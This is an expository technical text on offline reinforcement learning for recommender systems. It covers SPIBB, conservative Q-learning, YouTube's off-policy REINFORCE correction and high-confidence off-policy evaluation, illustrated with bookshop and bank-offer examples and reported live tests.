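A shop that already runs a recommender can skip the simulator and train a new policy directly on its log of suggestions and responses, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The railway timetable problem recurs here because training favors the books with the highest estimates, and these are often the books with the least data.

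### How missing data turns into a high score

Suppose the log holds 400 suggestions to customers with one particular basket.

| Book | Showings | Sales | Sales rate in the log | True sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 300 | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| Biography | 96 | 12 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Poetry | 4 | 1 | 25% | 2% |

The old policy shows the three books 75%, 24% and 1% of the time, and 10.5% of its suggestions lead to a sale. A learner that chooses by the averages will show everyone the poetry. Its estimated sale rate will be 25%, but its true rate will be 2%.

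The poetry book was lucky, since a book with a 2% sales rate has only an 8% chance of selling at all in four showings. But the learner takes the maximum over the whole catalogue. If 50 such books have had four showings each, there is a 98% chance that at least one has sold, and any that has sold will have a logged sales rate of at least 25%.

In a sequential problem the error also spreads, because the value of a suggestion includes the highest value in the next state. If every sale earns €4, the best suggestion for this basket is worth €0.50, but the estimate from the log is €1.00. With γ = 0.9, an earlier suggestion that leads a customer to this basket gets €0.90 of credit instead of €0.45, so one lucky sale can distort the suggestions for other baskets.

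If a learner on a live site overestimates an item, it can show the item, observe the poor response and correct the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot do this. Neural networks make the problem worse because they also assign values to choices the log doesn't contain. A standard precaution is to use the lower of two networks' estimates, but on one simulated robot task this still overstated the policy's value by about 26 trillion points.

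A longer log doesn't always help either. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) found that even large logs contained some state-action pairs only once or twice, because the old policy rarely chose them. In their tests, ordinary learning didn't improve steadily as the log grew.

### Copying the old policy where the log is thin

Laroche and colleagues' remedy, SPIBB, takes its name from the title of their paper. The shop chooses a threshold N and counts how often the log contains each pair of state and item. The new policy then follows two rules:

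- If the log contains a pair fewer than N times, the new policy gives that item exactly the probability it had under the baseline policy.
- All the remaining probability in that state goes to the item with the highest estimated value among those with at least N showings.

With N = 20, the poetry book keeps its 1% and the biography gets the other 99%. The new policy sells a book 12.4% of the time, almost two percentage points more than the old one. With N = 100, the biography also falls below the threshold, so it keeps its 24%, the thriller keeps its 75%, and the policy doesn't change. With N = 4, the poetry book meets the threshold and gets 100%.

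A second version of SPIBB treats the baseline probability as a maximum for items with little data. If the poetry book had sold no copies, this version would drop it, while the original would keep showing it 1% of the time. The second version has no proof of safety, but it did better in most of the tests.

For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

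ζ = [ 4 · V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √( (2 / N) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

V_max is the largest possible total reward, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of items. The formula requires far more data than the example has. With one state, three books, no later rewards, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of N = 20, the first term is 2.96. This rules out nothing, because a sales rate can't fall by more than 1. To rule out any loss, the shop would need about 500,000 showings each of the thriller and the biography.

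The practical case for SPIBB rests on experiments, in which Laroche and colleagues got good results with a threshold N between 5 and 20. They generated 100,000 random logs from a small maze, used several methods to train a policy on each, and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning produced some catastrophic policies, whereas the second version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, ordinary learning with a neural network did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average, and with N of at least 8 it also improved the worst tenth of the runs. A later variant, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), did better than SPIBB on both safety and average performance with N = 10.

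SPIBB can change the old policy only where the log has enough data. When the baseline was poor and the log was small, SPIBB stayed too close to the baseline, and ordinary learning did better. A shop like Mitos would run into the same limit. It has about 22 showings a year for the average sequence of three purchases, spread over all the titles. With N = 20, SPIBB would leave the old policy unchanged for most of these sequences, unless the shop grouped its books or customers.

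### Scoring thin evidence low

Pessimism lets the learner choose any item but gives low scores to items with little data in the logs. The simplest version scores each book by the lower end of a confidence interval. With 90% intervals, the biography scores 8.0%, the thriller 7.5% and the poetry 5.8%, so the shop shows everyone the biography.

That works when a shop can count showings, but with millions of situations most counts are zero. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), Kumar and colleagues' method, builds the pessimism into the training of the value estimates. In its main form, it looks for the function Q that minimises

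α · E[ ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ]

Both averages are over the log, and π₀ is the logging policy. The squared error is ordinary value learning, with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state as the target. The term multiplied by α is the penalty. Its logarithm behaves like a smooth maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest estimates. The part after the minus sign pushes up the estimates of items that π₀ often showed. If an item has a high estimate but was rarely shown, almost nothing offsets the downward push.

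Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is a lower bound on its true value. They also show that a closely related version of the penalty amounts to maximising the reward estimated from the log, minus α times

Σₐ π(a | s) · [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 ]

This sum is 1/0.24 − 1 = 3.2 for a policy that always shows the biography and 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 for one that always shows the poetry. With α = 0.01, the best compromise for the three books is 47% thriller, 45% biography and 8% poetry. This policy sells 10.5% of the time, no more than the old one, because the extra poetry suggestions cancel the gain from the biography.

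The penalty depends on a book's share of the showings, not their number. Four showings out of 400 incur the same penalty as 4,000 out of 400,000, although the larger sample would have exposed the poetry book. But CQL needs no counts or separate estimate of the logging policy, and Kumar and colleagues added it to existing programs in about 20 lines of code.

Trained on 1% of the recorded play from the video game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the best earlier method. On several simulated-robot datasets that mixed recordings from different policies, it scored two to three times as high as competing methods. The robot results are encouraging for a shop that has changed its recommender several times, because its logs also mix policies.

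Too much pessimism is also harmful, since it can hide improvements that the log supports. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this pessimism by learning from several recorded steps at a time. Their method beat single-step methods on a standard set of offline tests.

### When pessimism and closeness disagree

Being pessimistic about value and staying close to the logging policy are different aims that can lead to opposite choices, although conservative Q-learning (CQL) shows how easily the first can turn into the second.

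Suppose a log of 100,000 recommendations contains 99,000 of a paperback, which sold 10% of the time, and 1,000 of a field guide, which sold 20% of the time. The lower end of the field guide's confidence interval is about 18%, well above the paperback's rate, so a pessimistic learner recommends the field guide to everyone and roughly doubles sales. A learner that may move at most 10 percentage points of probability away from the old policy can raise the field guide's share only from 1% to 11%, which gives an overall sales rate of 11.1%.

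Suppose the old recommender has just started giving half of its suggestions in some situation to a new novel, and the log contains five showings and no sales. A pessimistic learner drops the novel, while SPIBB in its original form keeps showing it half the time. Which is better depends on whether there was a good reason to promote the novel, such as an editor's knowledge of the author.

Laroche and colleagues' maze experiment shows how pessimism can fail. One method they tested prepares for the worst case consistent with the log. It learned to stay in the middle of the maze, where the log had the most data, and never went for the goal. Another method subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions. It behaved like ordinary learning with the penalty set at 0.002, did very well at 0.003 and ignored the goal at 0.004. An owner who can't test a policy on customers has no easy way to find such a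 precise setting. Staying close to the old policy is less fragile if that policy is decent, because at worst the shop repeats what it already does.

### Reweighting the log at YouTube

At YouTube, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) adjusted the policy directly instead of estimating a value for every video. Their method, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, builds on REINFORCE, which goes through the recorded choices and makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

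Applied to a log without any correction, this method mostly copies the old policy. Each item's share ends up proportional to its old share times its average reward, so the three books would get 70%, 28% and 2%. If the true rates held and the shop retrained this way on each new log, the biography would take six generations to overtake the thriller.

Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each recorded choice by its importance weight. A further multiplier allows for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. The direction in which to change the policy is

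Σ [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ] · K · (1 − π(a | s))^(K−1) · R · ∇ ln π(a | s)

The sum runs over the log. R is the reward over the following hours, ∇ ln π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the recorded choice more likely, and K is the number of draws that make up a page. With K = 16, the multiplier is 13.8 for a video with a 1% probability on each draw, 3.3 at 10% and almost zero at 50%. Once a video is nearly certain to appear on the page, training stops raising its probability, so the probabilities of other good videos can rise. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that the others don't affect its reward.

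Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the same network to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the user's history. YouTube could not simply store these probabilities because the log came from many recommenders, some of which the team did not control and some of which followed fixed rules.

Chen and colleagues also leave out most of the full correction for sequences, because it multiplies the weights of successive choices, and ten weights of 2 multiply to 1,024. They keep only the weight for the choice in question, which makes the result slightly biased but much more stable. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the weights over several steps to correct for the later choices as well.

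Importance weights correct for the old policy's preferences, but not for chance results in the logs. With one suggestion at a time, the fully weighted method would again suggest only the poetry book. Chen and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by capping each weight at e³, or about 20. With that cap, the policy in the example ends up suggesting the biography 60% of the time and the poetry book 40%. With a cap of 5, the split is 90% to 10%, and 11.5% of suggestions lead to a sale.

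| Method | Thriller | Biography | Poetry | Sales rate expected from the log | True sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 75% | 24% | 1% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Highest average | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| SPIBB, N = 20 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Bottom of 90% interval | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| CQL penalty, α = 0.01 | 47% | 45% | 8% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| REINFORCE, no weights | 70% | 28% | 2% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
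| REINFORCE, weights capped at 20 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 17.5% | 8.3% |

The ranking depends on the invented counts and settings. If the poetry book had sold nothing, choosing the book with the highest average would also have led to the biography.

Live tests at YouTube support the cap. When Chen and colleagues raised it from e³ to e⁵ (about 148), users' viewing time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the policy had overfitted to a few recorded choices that happened to earn a high reward, as the poetry book did.

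The importance weights alone made no significant difference to watch time, though users watched 0.53% more videos. Adding the multiplier for several videos then raised watch time by 0.85%. These gains can't be added together because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, each improved system became the control for the next test. The model was also only one of many that proposed videos, and a separate system ranked the proposals before users saw them. The model kept training on data less than a day old, so the results don't show how well a policy trained on a fixed log would have performed over time.

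### Recent live tests

Offline learning has since spread to several large Chinese platforms. At Taobao, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logs to choose an advertising channel for each user and to decide which users are worth spending money on (*Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems*). They call putting an untrained learner into a live advertising system "destructive for revenue and user experience".

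In their live test, Liu and colleagues took the part of the model that summarises a user's history and fed its output into Taobao's click predictor. The learned policy did not choose any ads, so the test is weaker evidence than it first appears. Their offline comparison is also limited, because it mainly scores how often a model predicts the recorded choice, and a perfect copy of the old policy would get a perfect score on that measure. They report that value-based methods, including CQL, did markedly worse on the log where clicks and purchases were rarer. A bookshop's log would be similarly sparse.

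Most of the newest systems are generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. Engineers first train them to imitate recorded behaviour and then tune them towards a reward. *GenRec* (2026) tested both stages side by side on the home page of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Most of the gain came from imitation, and tuning added about 0.9% more clicks and 1.3% more transactions.

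*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from JD.com, shows how tuning can make recommendations worse. The reward came from the shop's ranking model, which had learned only from items that customers had seen. As training raised the generator's reward scores, the share of cases in which the customer's actual next item appeared among its top ten recommendations fell from 11.0% to 10.4%, and the share of identifiers that matched no real product rose from 0.08% to 0.89%.

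Xu and colleagues then used the reward only in cases that passed two checks, and had the generator imitate the log in the rest. The generator's confidence in the item the customer chose had to be low, and the ranking model had to place that item near the top and irrelevant ones near the bottom. In a preliminary analysis, only about 12% or 13% of cases passed. The top-ten figure rose to 11.6%, and invented identifiers stayed at 0.27%.

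*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method at Kuaishou that raises the probability of items with a high predicted reward but penalizes moving away from the original generator's choices. The generator doesn't need to be retrained.

| Live test | Compared with | Size or length | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao, click predictor with added user summary | Existing type of click predictor | 1% of traffic, 48 hours | Revenue per thousand ad views +0.23% |
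| JD.com home page, imitation only | Existing recommender | 10% of traffic, one month | Clicks +8.5%, transactions +7.3% |
| JD.com home page, imitation and reward tuning | Existing recommender | 10% of traffic, one month | Clicks +9.5%, transactions +8.7% |
| JD.com, reward used only after two checks | Production system | 24 to 31 March | Item page views +0.43% |
| Kuaishou live streams, reward-guided choice | Production system | Two weeks | Click rate +0.39%, watch time +0.69% |

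Every test compares one trained system with another, and none includes an untrained learner, so the figures can't show how much random exploration the logs replaced. They show that a site can introduce a policy trained on logs without an obvious loss, at least when it already has a strong recommender and a lot of data. The Taobao result needs particular caution because 48 hours is short and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for a very small gain.

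### Inherited blind spots

All these methods largely keep the old recommender's blind spots. If the old policy never showed a book to a certain kind of customer, the pair lies outside the log's support. SPIBB will never show that kind of customer the book, and CQL's penalty grows without limit as the book's share of the log approaches zero. Importance weights don't help either. Xu and colleagues say that reward models also inherit the blind spots of their logs.

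A policy that stays within the log's coverage can still change recommendations a lot. After YouTube introduced importance weights, the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos nearly tripled. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar shift on 1688, an Alibaba marketplace, in a 15-day test that ended in October 2026. The new model showed users more of the rarely seen products, and users clicked on a larger share of them. The value of goods sold was 3.4% higher than with the existing generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%). These results suggest that such policies don't have to narrow the selection, but they don't show that the policies can find good items nobody has been shown.

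Generative recommenders may generalize slightly beyond the products in the logs, because similar products share parts of their identifiers and the model can use responses to one to predict responses to another. Predictions for products missing from the logs are still guesses, though.

In another YouTube test, Chen and colleagues measured the value of adding partly random recommendations to the log. They trained two models on equal amounts of data. The first used data only from users who always got the highest-scoring videos. The second also used data from 5% of users, whose videos the system had drawn partly at random from the likelier candidates. Watch time was 0.07% higher with the second model and its random draws, a small but statistically significant gain.

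The choice of method also affects what the next log will contain. Pessimism and the second version of SPIBB stop showing a book that looks bad after only a few showings, so the shop never learns whether the poor results were bad luck. The original SPIBB keeps whatever exploration the old policy did. The poetry book would keep its 1% of suggestions and reach 20 showings after 2,000 suggestions in total. By then its estimate would probably be low enough for the shop to drop it. A book with no showings would keep its probability of zero under the original SPIBB. The shop can list the pairs below the threshold and choose which to try on real customers, though at Mitos that list would include nearly all of the 1.3 billion pairs.

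## Testing a policy on logs before it goes live

A shop that has trained a policy on its log still has to decide whether to launch the policy. The training program's forecast is a poor guide, since it can be a 25% sales rate for a poetry book that actually sells 2% of the time. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by another policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. The high-confidence version replaces the best guess with a lower bound, a figure that the policy's true value very probably exceeds.

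*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds a launch rule on such bounds. The site owner chooses a minimum value, such as the value of the baseline policy, and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The method uses the log to search for a better policy and returns either one that has passed its test or "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ, which is the limit described earlier for a single policy. If it finds no solution, the site keeps its current policy.

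### Weighting several visits by one customer

The one-step propensity estimate gives each logged choice an importance weight. For a customer who visits several times, the weight has to cover the whole history. Under a policy π, the probability of a history is

Pr(history | π) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The P terms describe the customer and the π terms describe the site. Under the logging policy π₀ the P terms are the same, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

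w = Pr(history | π) / Pr(history | π₀) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

The shop therefore doesn't need a model of its customers. It multiplies each customer's discounted total of rewards, R, by w, and the average of these importance-weighted returns over many customers is the new policy's value:

Σ Pr(history | π₀) · w · R = Σ Pr(history | π) · R = V(π)

The estimate of a new policy's performance is too low on average if it makes offers the logged policy could never have made in the same situation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that their lower bound on performance still holds in that case.

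Suppose a bank's website has seven offers and the log comes from a policy that picked among them uniformly at random. The new policy shows its top-ranked offer 90% of the time and each of the other six 1.67% of the time. When the logged offer is the top-ranked one, the weight for that visit is 0.9 / (1/7) = 6.3. Otherwise it is about 0.12.

| Visits | Weight if every offer matches | Share of customers who match every time |
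|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 40 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 250 | 1 in 343 |
| 5 | 9,924 | 1 in 16,807 |

Only one customer in 16,807 matches on all five visits, but such customers account for 59% of the total weight on average. A log of 4,000 customers with five visits each has a 79% chance of containing no such customer, in which case the estimate will usually be too low. If the log does contain one, a single click on that customer's fifth visit raises the estimated average by about 2.5 clicks per customer, ignoring discounting.

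A simple change reduces the problem. An offer on the fifth visit can't affect a click on the first, so the shop can weight each reward using only the choices made up to that point:

estimate for one customer = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · rₜ · Πⱼ≤ₜ π(aⱼ | sⱼ) / π₀(aⱼ | sⱼ)

A click on the first visit now has a weight of 6.3, whatever the bank showed later. This estimate remains unbiased and varies less, but a click on the fifth visit can still have a weight of 9,924.

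### Three lower bounds

These rare, enormous weights make the usual guarantees useless. Thomas and colleagues show this on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The weighted returns from 100,000 simulated runs averaged 0.191 and reached at most about 316, but the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. A textbook inequality that depends on that maximum gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a score that can't fall below zero.

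Their remedy is to cap every weighted return at some value c. Capping can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With X̄ and s as the mean and standard deviation of the n capped returns, the bound is

X̄ − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s · √( 2 · ln(2/δ) / n )

A low cap removes much of the average, and a high one makes the middle term large. The method chooses the cap, c, on a twentieth of the data and calculates the bound on the rest. The bound for the car was 0.154. This concentration inequality doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution, but it assumes that customers are independent and that future customers will behave like past ones.

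Student's t-test also assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed. Its bound, X̄ − t · s / √n, uses the uncapped returns, with t about 1.645 for a large log and δ = 0.05. The third option, the bootstrap, resamples the logged returns with replacement 2,000 times, averages each sample and takes a low percentile of those averages, with corrections for bias and skew. It assumes that the log shows the true spread of returns, which fails if the log misses the rare customer with a huge weight.

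To compare the first two, suppose each of the bank's customers visits once, and that they click on the offer the new policy is most likely to show them 6% of the time and on any other offer 3% of the time. The random policy then gets clicks on 3.4% of visits and the new one on 5.7%. The table gives the 95% bounds for logs that match these rates exactly, leaving aside the data used to choose c.

| Random visits in the log | t-test | Concentration inequality |
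|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.6% | Below zero |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 5.4% | 5.1% |

If the floor is the random policy's 3.4%, the new policy passes the t-test with 2,000 visits but needs about 10,000 to pass under the concentration inequality. The bootstrap's bound would be slightly higher than the t-test's because the weighted clicks have a long upper tail.

The concentration inequality needs extra data but provides a real guarantee. When Thomas and colleagues tested the bounds on 100,000 samples from a long-tailed distribution, it never gave a bound above the true average. The t-test was too cautious with small samples and approached the permitted 5% error rate with large ones, while the bootstrap stayed close to 5% throughout. Because the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the permitted rate, Thomas and colleagues call methods that use them "semi-safe". *A Survey of Reinforcement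 Learning For Economics* describes a high-confidence bound as a "safety certificate" that is valid only if the tail is treated in a way that meets the bound's requirements.

Thomas (2015), in the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a popular refinement, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of customers, can make a worse new policy look better than it is. The refinement makes estimates much steadier, but with a single customer the weight cancels out, leaving the old policy's return. With little data, the estimate is therefore biased towards the old policy's return. In some tests on a small grid, the bootstrap with this refinement had an error rate far above 5%, but it seldom made a worse policy appear to beat the old one, which is the mistake an owner cares about most.

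### Keeping the test data unseen

The bounds apply to a policy chosen without looking at the test data. If a shop tests 50 bad policies independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. A learning program that searches thousands of policies for the highest bound would almost certainly find one that scored well by luck.

Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the customers for training and keep four-fifths to test a single candidate once. They search for the policy with the best predicted value among those that seem likely to pass. To avoid policies with high predicted values that would be hard to verify, they estimate the bound each policy would get from a test set of the planned size. When data are scarce, they also mix the candidate with the initial policy. An equal mixture can change an offer's probability from 40% only to between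 20% and 70%.

A shop that wants to compare several candidate policies can make the bound on each one stricter. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) does this for a fixed list of advertising policies by dividing the permitted error among them, and labels each policy certified, dominated or unresolved. In one replay of past data, one policy was certified, one was unresolved and 17 were dominated. Adding "unresolved" to pass and fail is useful because the owner can see where more data could change the decision.

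The same problem returns when a shop repeats the procedure. The improvement paper originally put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this to

Probability( at least one bad policy in k rounds ) ≤ min( 1, k · δ )

With δ = 5%, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after 20, when it no longer rules anything out. A shop that updates monthly and wants a 5% limit for the whole year would have to set δ at about 0.4% per round. With the t-test, that takes roughly 2.6 times as much data for the same margin of error. The limit may be looser than necessary. If the rounds were independent, it would be 40% after ten, but they share training data, so Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure also holds.

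Thomas and colleagues recommend a version that breaks the separation slightly by keeping old test data for later rounds. Earlier test results then influence which policy collects the next data, and so which candidate comes next. They argue that this influence is small and that a growing test set justifies it. Their repeated experiments used this version, so the proof doesn't fully cover the low error rates they measured.

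### Bank offers and simulated customers

Theocharous and colleagues applied the bounds to real records from two banks' websites. The first campaign ran for a month with seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, of which about 20,000 came from offers chosen at random. The second had twelve offers and 4,000,000 interactions, including 250,000 random ones. Each customer was assigned to random or targeted offers on their first visit and stayed in that group for the rest of the campaign.

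The researchers used the targeted records for training and split the random ones into a validation set and a test set. They trained one policy to maximise immediate clicks and another to maximise clicks over a customer's repeated visits. The second kind of training doesn't improve a policy steadily, so after each round they calculated a lower bound from the validation data and kept the version with the highest bound. They then calculated the final bound from the test data.

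As designed, the short-term policy got more clicks per visit and the long-term policy got more clicks per customer. But only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so the campaigns provide little evidence about long sequences. The scarcity of repeat visits also explains how the method could work with so few random records. With twelve offers, the weight after five matching visits would be about 147,000, and only one customer in 248,832 would match on all five.

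The other marketing studies used simulators trained on companies' data. For the evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues simulated customers who saw one of two types of advertisement on each of 20 visits. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per customer and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. They needed two million simulated customers to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was any better. At that point the lower bound on its clicks per customer was 0.077, less than 1% above the old policy's average. With five million customers, the bound rose to 0.0803. The company had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but Mitos, with 900 customers a day, would need about six years to collect two million.

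Thomas's dissertation needed far fewer simulated customers, using another company's data, at most ten visits per customer and a better estimator. With 100,000 customers, it proved that a new policy's click rate was at least 0.447%. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%, and the old policy's was 0.432%.

In the improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues let the method propose its own policies, with the initial policy's estimated value as the floor and δ at 5%. They measured each marketing policy's value with 20,000 simulated customers and found that the method had never accepted a bad one. But they ran only ten marketing trials, and a method with a 5% error rate would probably make no errors in ten. In 100 trials on the car problem, the error rate was below 0.6%.

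None of these three 2015 papers reports launching a certified policy and comparing it with the old one on live customers. The bank results come closest, because the clicks were real and the random test data allowed a fair estimate, but they don't show whether the policies performed as predicted in live use.

### The banks had already explored

The certificates for the bank policies depended on random offers to real customers. The first bank had made about 10% of its offers at random, and the second about 6%. Like the other methods that use logs, high-confidence evaluation therefore relied on past exploration. Thomas says it is common in industry to give a small share of users a random policy.

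This is still much easier to accept than a random start. If the random offers had earned nothing, the first bank would have lost about 10% of its clicks, and the loss would have ended with the campaign. The bank also wanted to promote these offers. If a bookshop instead drew at random from all 15,000 titles, a new policy that showed one title 90% of the time would match one logged suggestion in 15,000, and that match would have a weight of 13,500 on the first visit.

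Exploration also continues after launch. Theocharous and colleagues tested policies that made 10% of their choices at random, so the certificate covers only the policy with that randomness included. More randomness makes a policy easier to certify but less useful. At 50%, the weight after five matching visits to the seven-offer site falls from 9,924 to 525, but half of the offers shown are not the one the policy ranks highest.

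### When customers change

All three bounds are valid only if future customers respond as past ones did. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a review of Adobe's work, says that marketing often violates this assumption because of trends and seasons. Suppose a policy's sales rate falls in a straight line from 5% to 3% over a year, so that the average in the log is 4%. With enough data, the lower bound will exceed a floor of 3.5%, and the shop will be confident that the policy meets the floor when its current rate is only 3%.

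In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues found large changes in three years of records from one company's website. Orders per visit differed significantly between the first 500 days and the next 500. They treated their estimates of a policy's performance as a time series and forecast the next value instead of averaging all the earlier ones. On the data with the most change, this halved the typical error, from 0.0068 to 0.0033 orders per visit. On a second company's data, which changed less, the error fell by about 14%. On a third, the two methods were about equally good.

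A better forecast alone doesn't give the owner a guarantee, so *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) puts a lower bound on the forecast and launches a new policy only if it passes a test on that bound. The guarantee depends on the trend continuing, and a competitor's sale or a news story can interrupt it.

Some changes come from the recommender itself. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, distinguish these from changes with outside causes. If a policy makes customers tired of the recommendation panel, a log from a policy that didn't will contain little sign of it. A shop with few customers needs its old records, so it can't easily drop them. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, warn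 that existing ways of reusing such records can introduce so much bias that no valid confidence interval is possible. They propose an estimator that uses a prediction model to include old data without that bias.

### Hidden causes and long histories

Correct propensities protect the estimate against hidden confounding, as in the example of the thriller and the atlas. The guarantees in the two 2015 papers by Thomas and colleagues also hold when the log records only part of the customer's situation, as long as the recorded part determines the probability of each offer.

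If an employee or an unrecorded rule influenced the offers, the stored probabilities are wrong, and the errors multiply over several visits. If each weight is 20% too high, the combined weight after five visits is about 2.5 times too high. None of the three bounds accounts for this, since they measure only the uncertainty from a limited number of customers. An owner who isn't sure how the site made its past choices should collect a small random log before trusting a certificate.

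Long histories make the weights vary widely even when every probability is right. In the example with seven offers, the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 5.7 with each visit, so five visits need roughly a thousand times as many customers as one visit for a similar spread in the weights. One later approach uses the ratio of how often the two policies would reach each situation and make each offer there, instead of multiplying the weights along the whole path. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the best achievable error then grows polynomially with the length of the history rather than exponentially. However, the shop has to estimate these ratios, and the recorded situation has to contain everything from the past that matters, so this approach protects less against missing information than multiplying the weights does.

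Simulated customers are another possible source of data. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to calculate confidence intervals from both real and synthetic records, which could help a bookshop with few customers.

### Old A/B tests as random logs

Many companies already have randomized data from ordinary A/B tests. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, September 2026) uses such tests to decide whether a system that adapts its choices to each customer is worth deploying. The work comes from the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú.

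They mainly use the doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's prediction q(s, a) of the reward and corrects it with the weighted errors in the log:

V̂(π) = average of { Σₐ π(a | s) · q(s, a) + [ π(a′ | s) / π₀(a′ | s) ] · ( r − q(s, a′) ) }

Here a′ is the logged choice and r is its reward. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the prediction model or the logging probabilities are correct. In a properly run A/B test the probabilities are known, so the model mainly reduces noise.

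An A/B test that compares only average response rates can miss differences between types of customers, as one of their simulations shows. Half of the simulated customers got version A of a treatment and half got version B. Customers of the first type responded to version A 80% of the time and to version B 10% of the time. For the third type the rates were reversed, and the second type responded to both equally. Each version had an average response rate of about 47%, so the A/B test would look like a tie. Policies that used the customer's type to choose a version had response rates of 69% to 71% on simulated customers. In another simulation, where one version was better for everyone, the adaptive policies did no better than always showing that version.

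The method gave a different recommendation for each of three public data sets. There was little reason to adapt in an email-marketing test with 64,000 customers, but strong reason to do so in an advertising data set with 2.5 million records. In a job-training data set with 614 people, the adaptive policies had no clear lead because of selection bias and too little overlap between the groups.

Alves and colleagues present this as a way to screen policies before launch, and they don't give a lower bound on performance with a fixed error rate. Their simulator used the same response rates that had generated the training data, so its results are a best case, and they report no live test. They consider only one-step choices. They point out that the offline estimate describes a fixed rule, while an adaptive system keeps changing as it learns. A bookshop's old test of two page layouts could show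 which customers prefer which layout, but it didn't vary the books at random.

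## Exploring after launch within a limit

Offline tests can give a shop a policy that is probably good, but the shop still has to show customers some untried suggestions after launch to learn about them.

### One safe slot and two uncertain ones

Shani and colleagues reserved the first of the three suggestions at Mitos for the best book and drew the other two by the Boltzmann rule, without excluding any title:

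Pr(show r) = exp( V(s · r) / τ ) / Σᵣ′ exp( V(s · r′) / τ )

V(s · r) is again the value of the state that buying book r leads to, including the profit. The formula as printed therefore depends on the value of a sale but not on its probability. For the customer with the detective novel, buying *Harbour* is worth €4.36. Suppose the gardening manual earns €4 and leads to no further sales. With τ = 0.5, this rule shows *Harbour* about twice as often as the manual, whereas a rule based on the value of the suggestion would show it five times as often. Among books with similar profits, the draw would be close to uniform. The running system may have scored books differently.

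A nearly uniform draw would at least cover the catalogue quickly. Mitos made about 3,500 suggestions a day in those two slots, enough to show each of its 15,000 titles about once every four days, though not in every state.

The cutoff that Shani and colleagues proposed but didn't use would limit the estimated loss from each suggestion, but the recommender would no longer be guaranteed to converge to the best policy. The cutoff can block a title because of its initial estimate, before any customer's response could correct that estimate.

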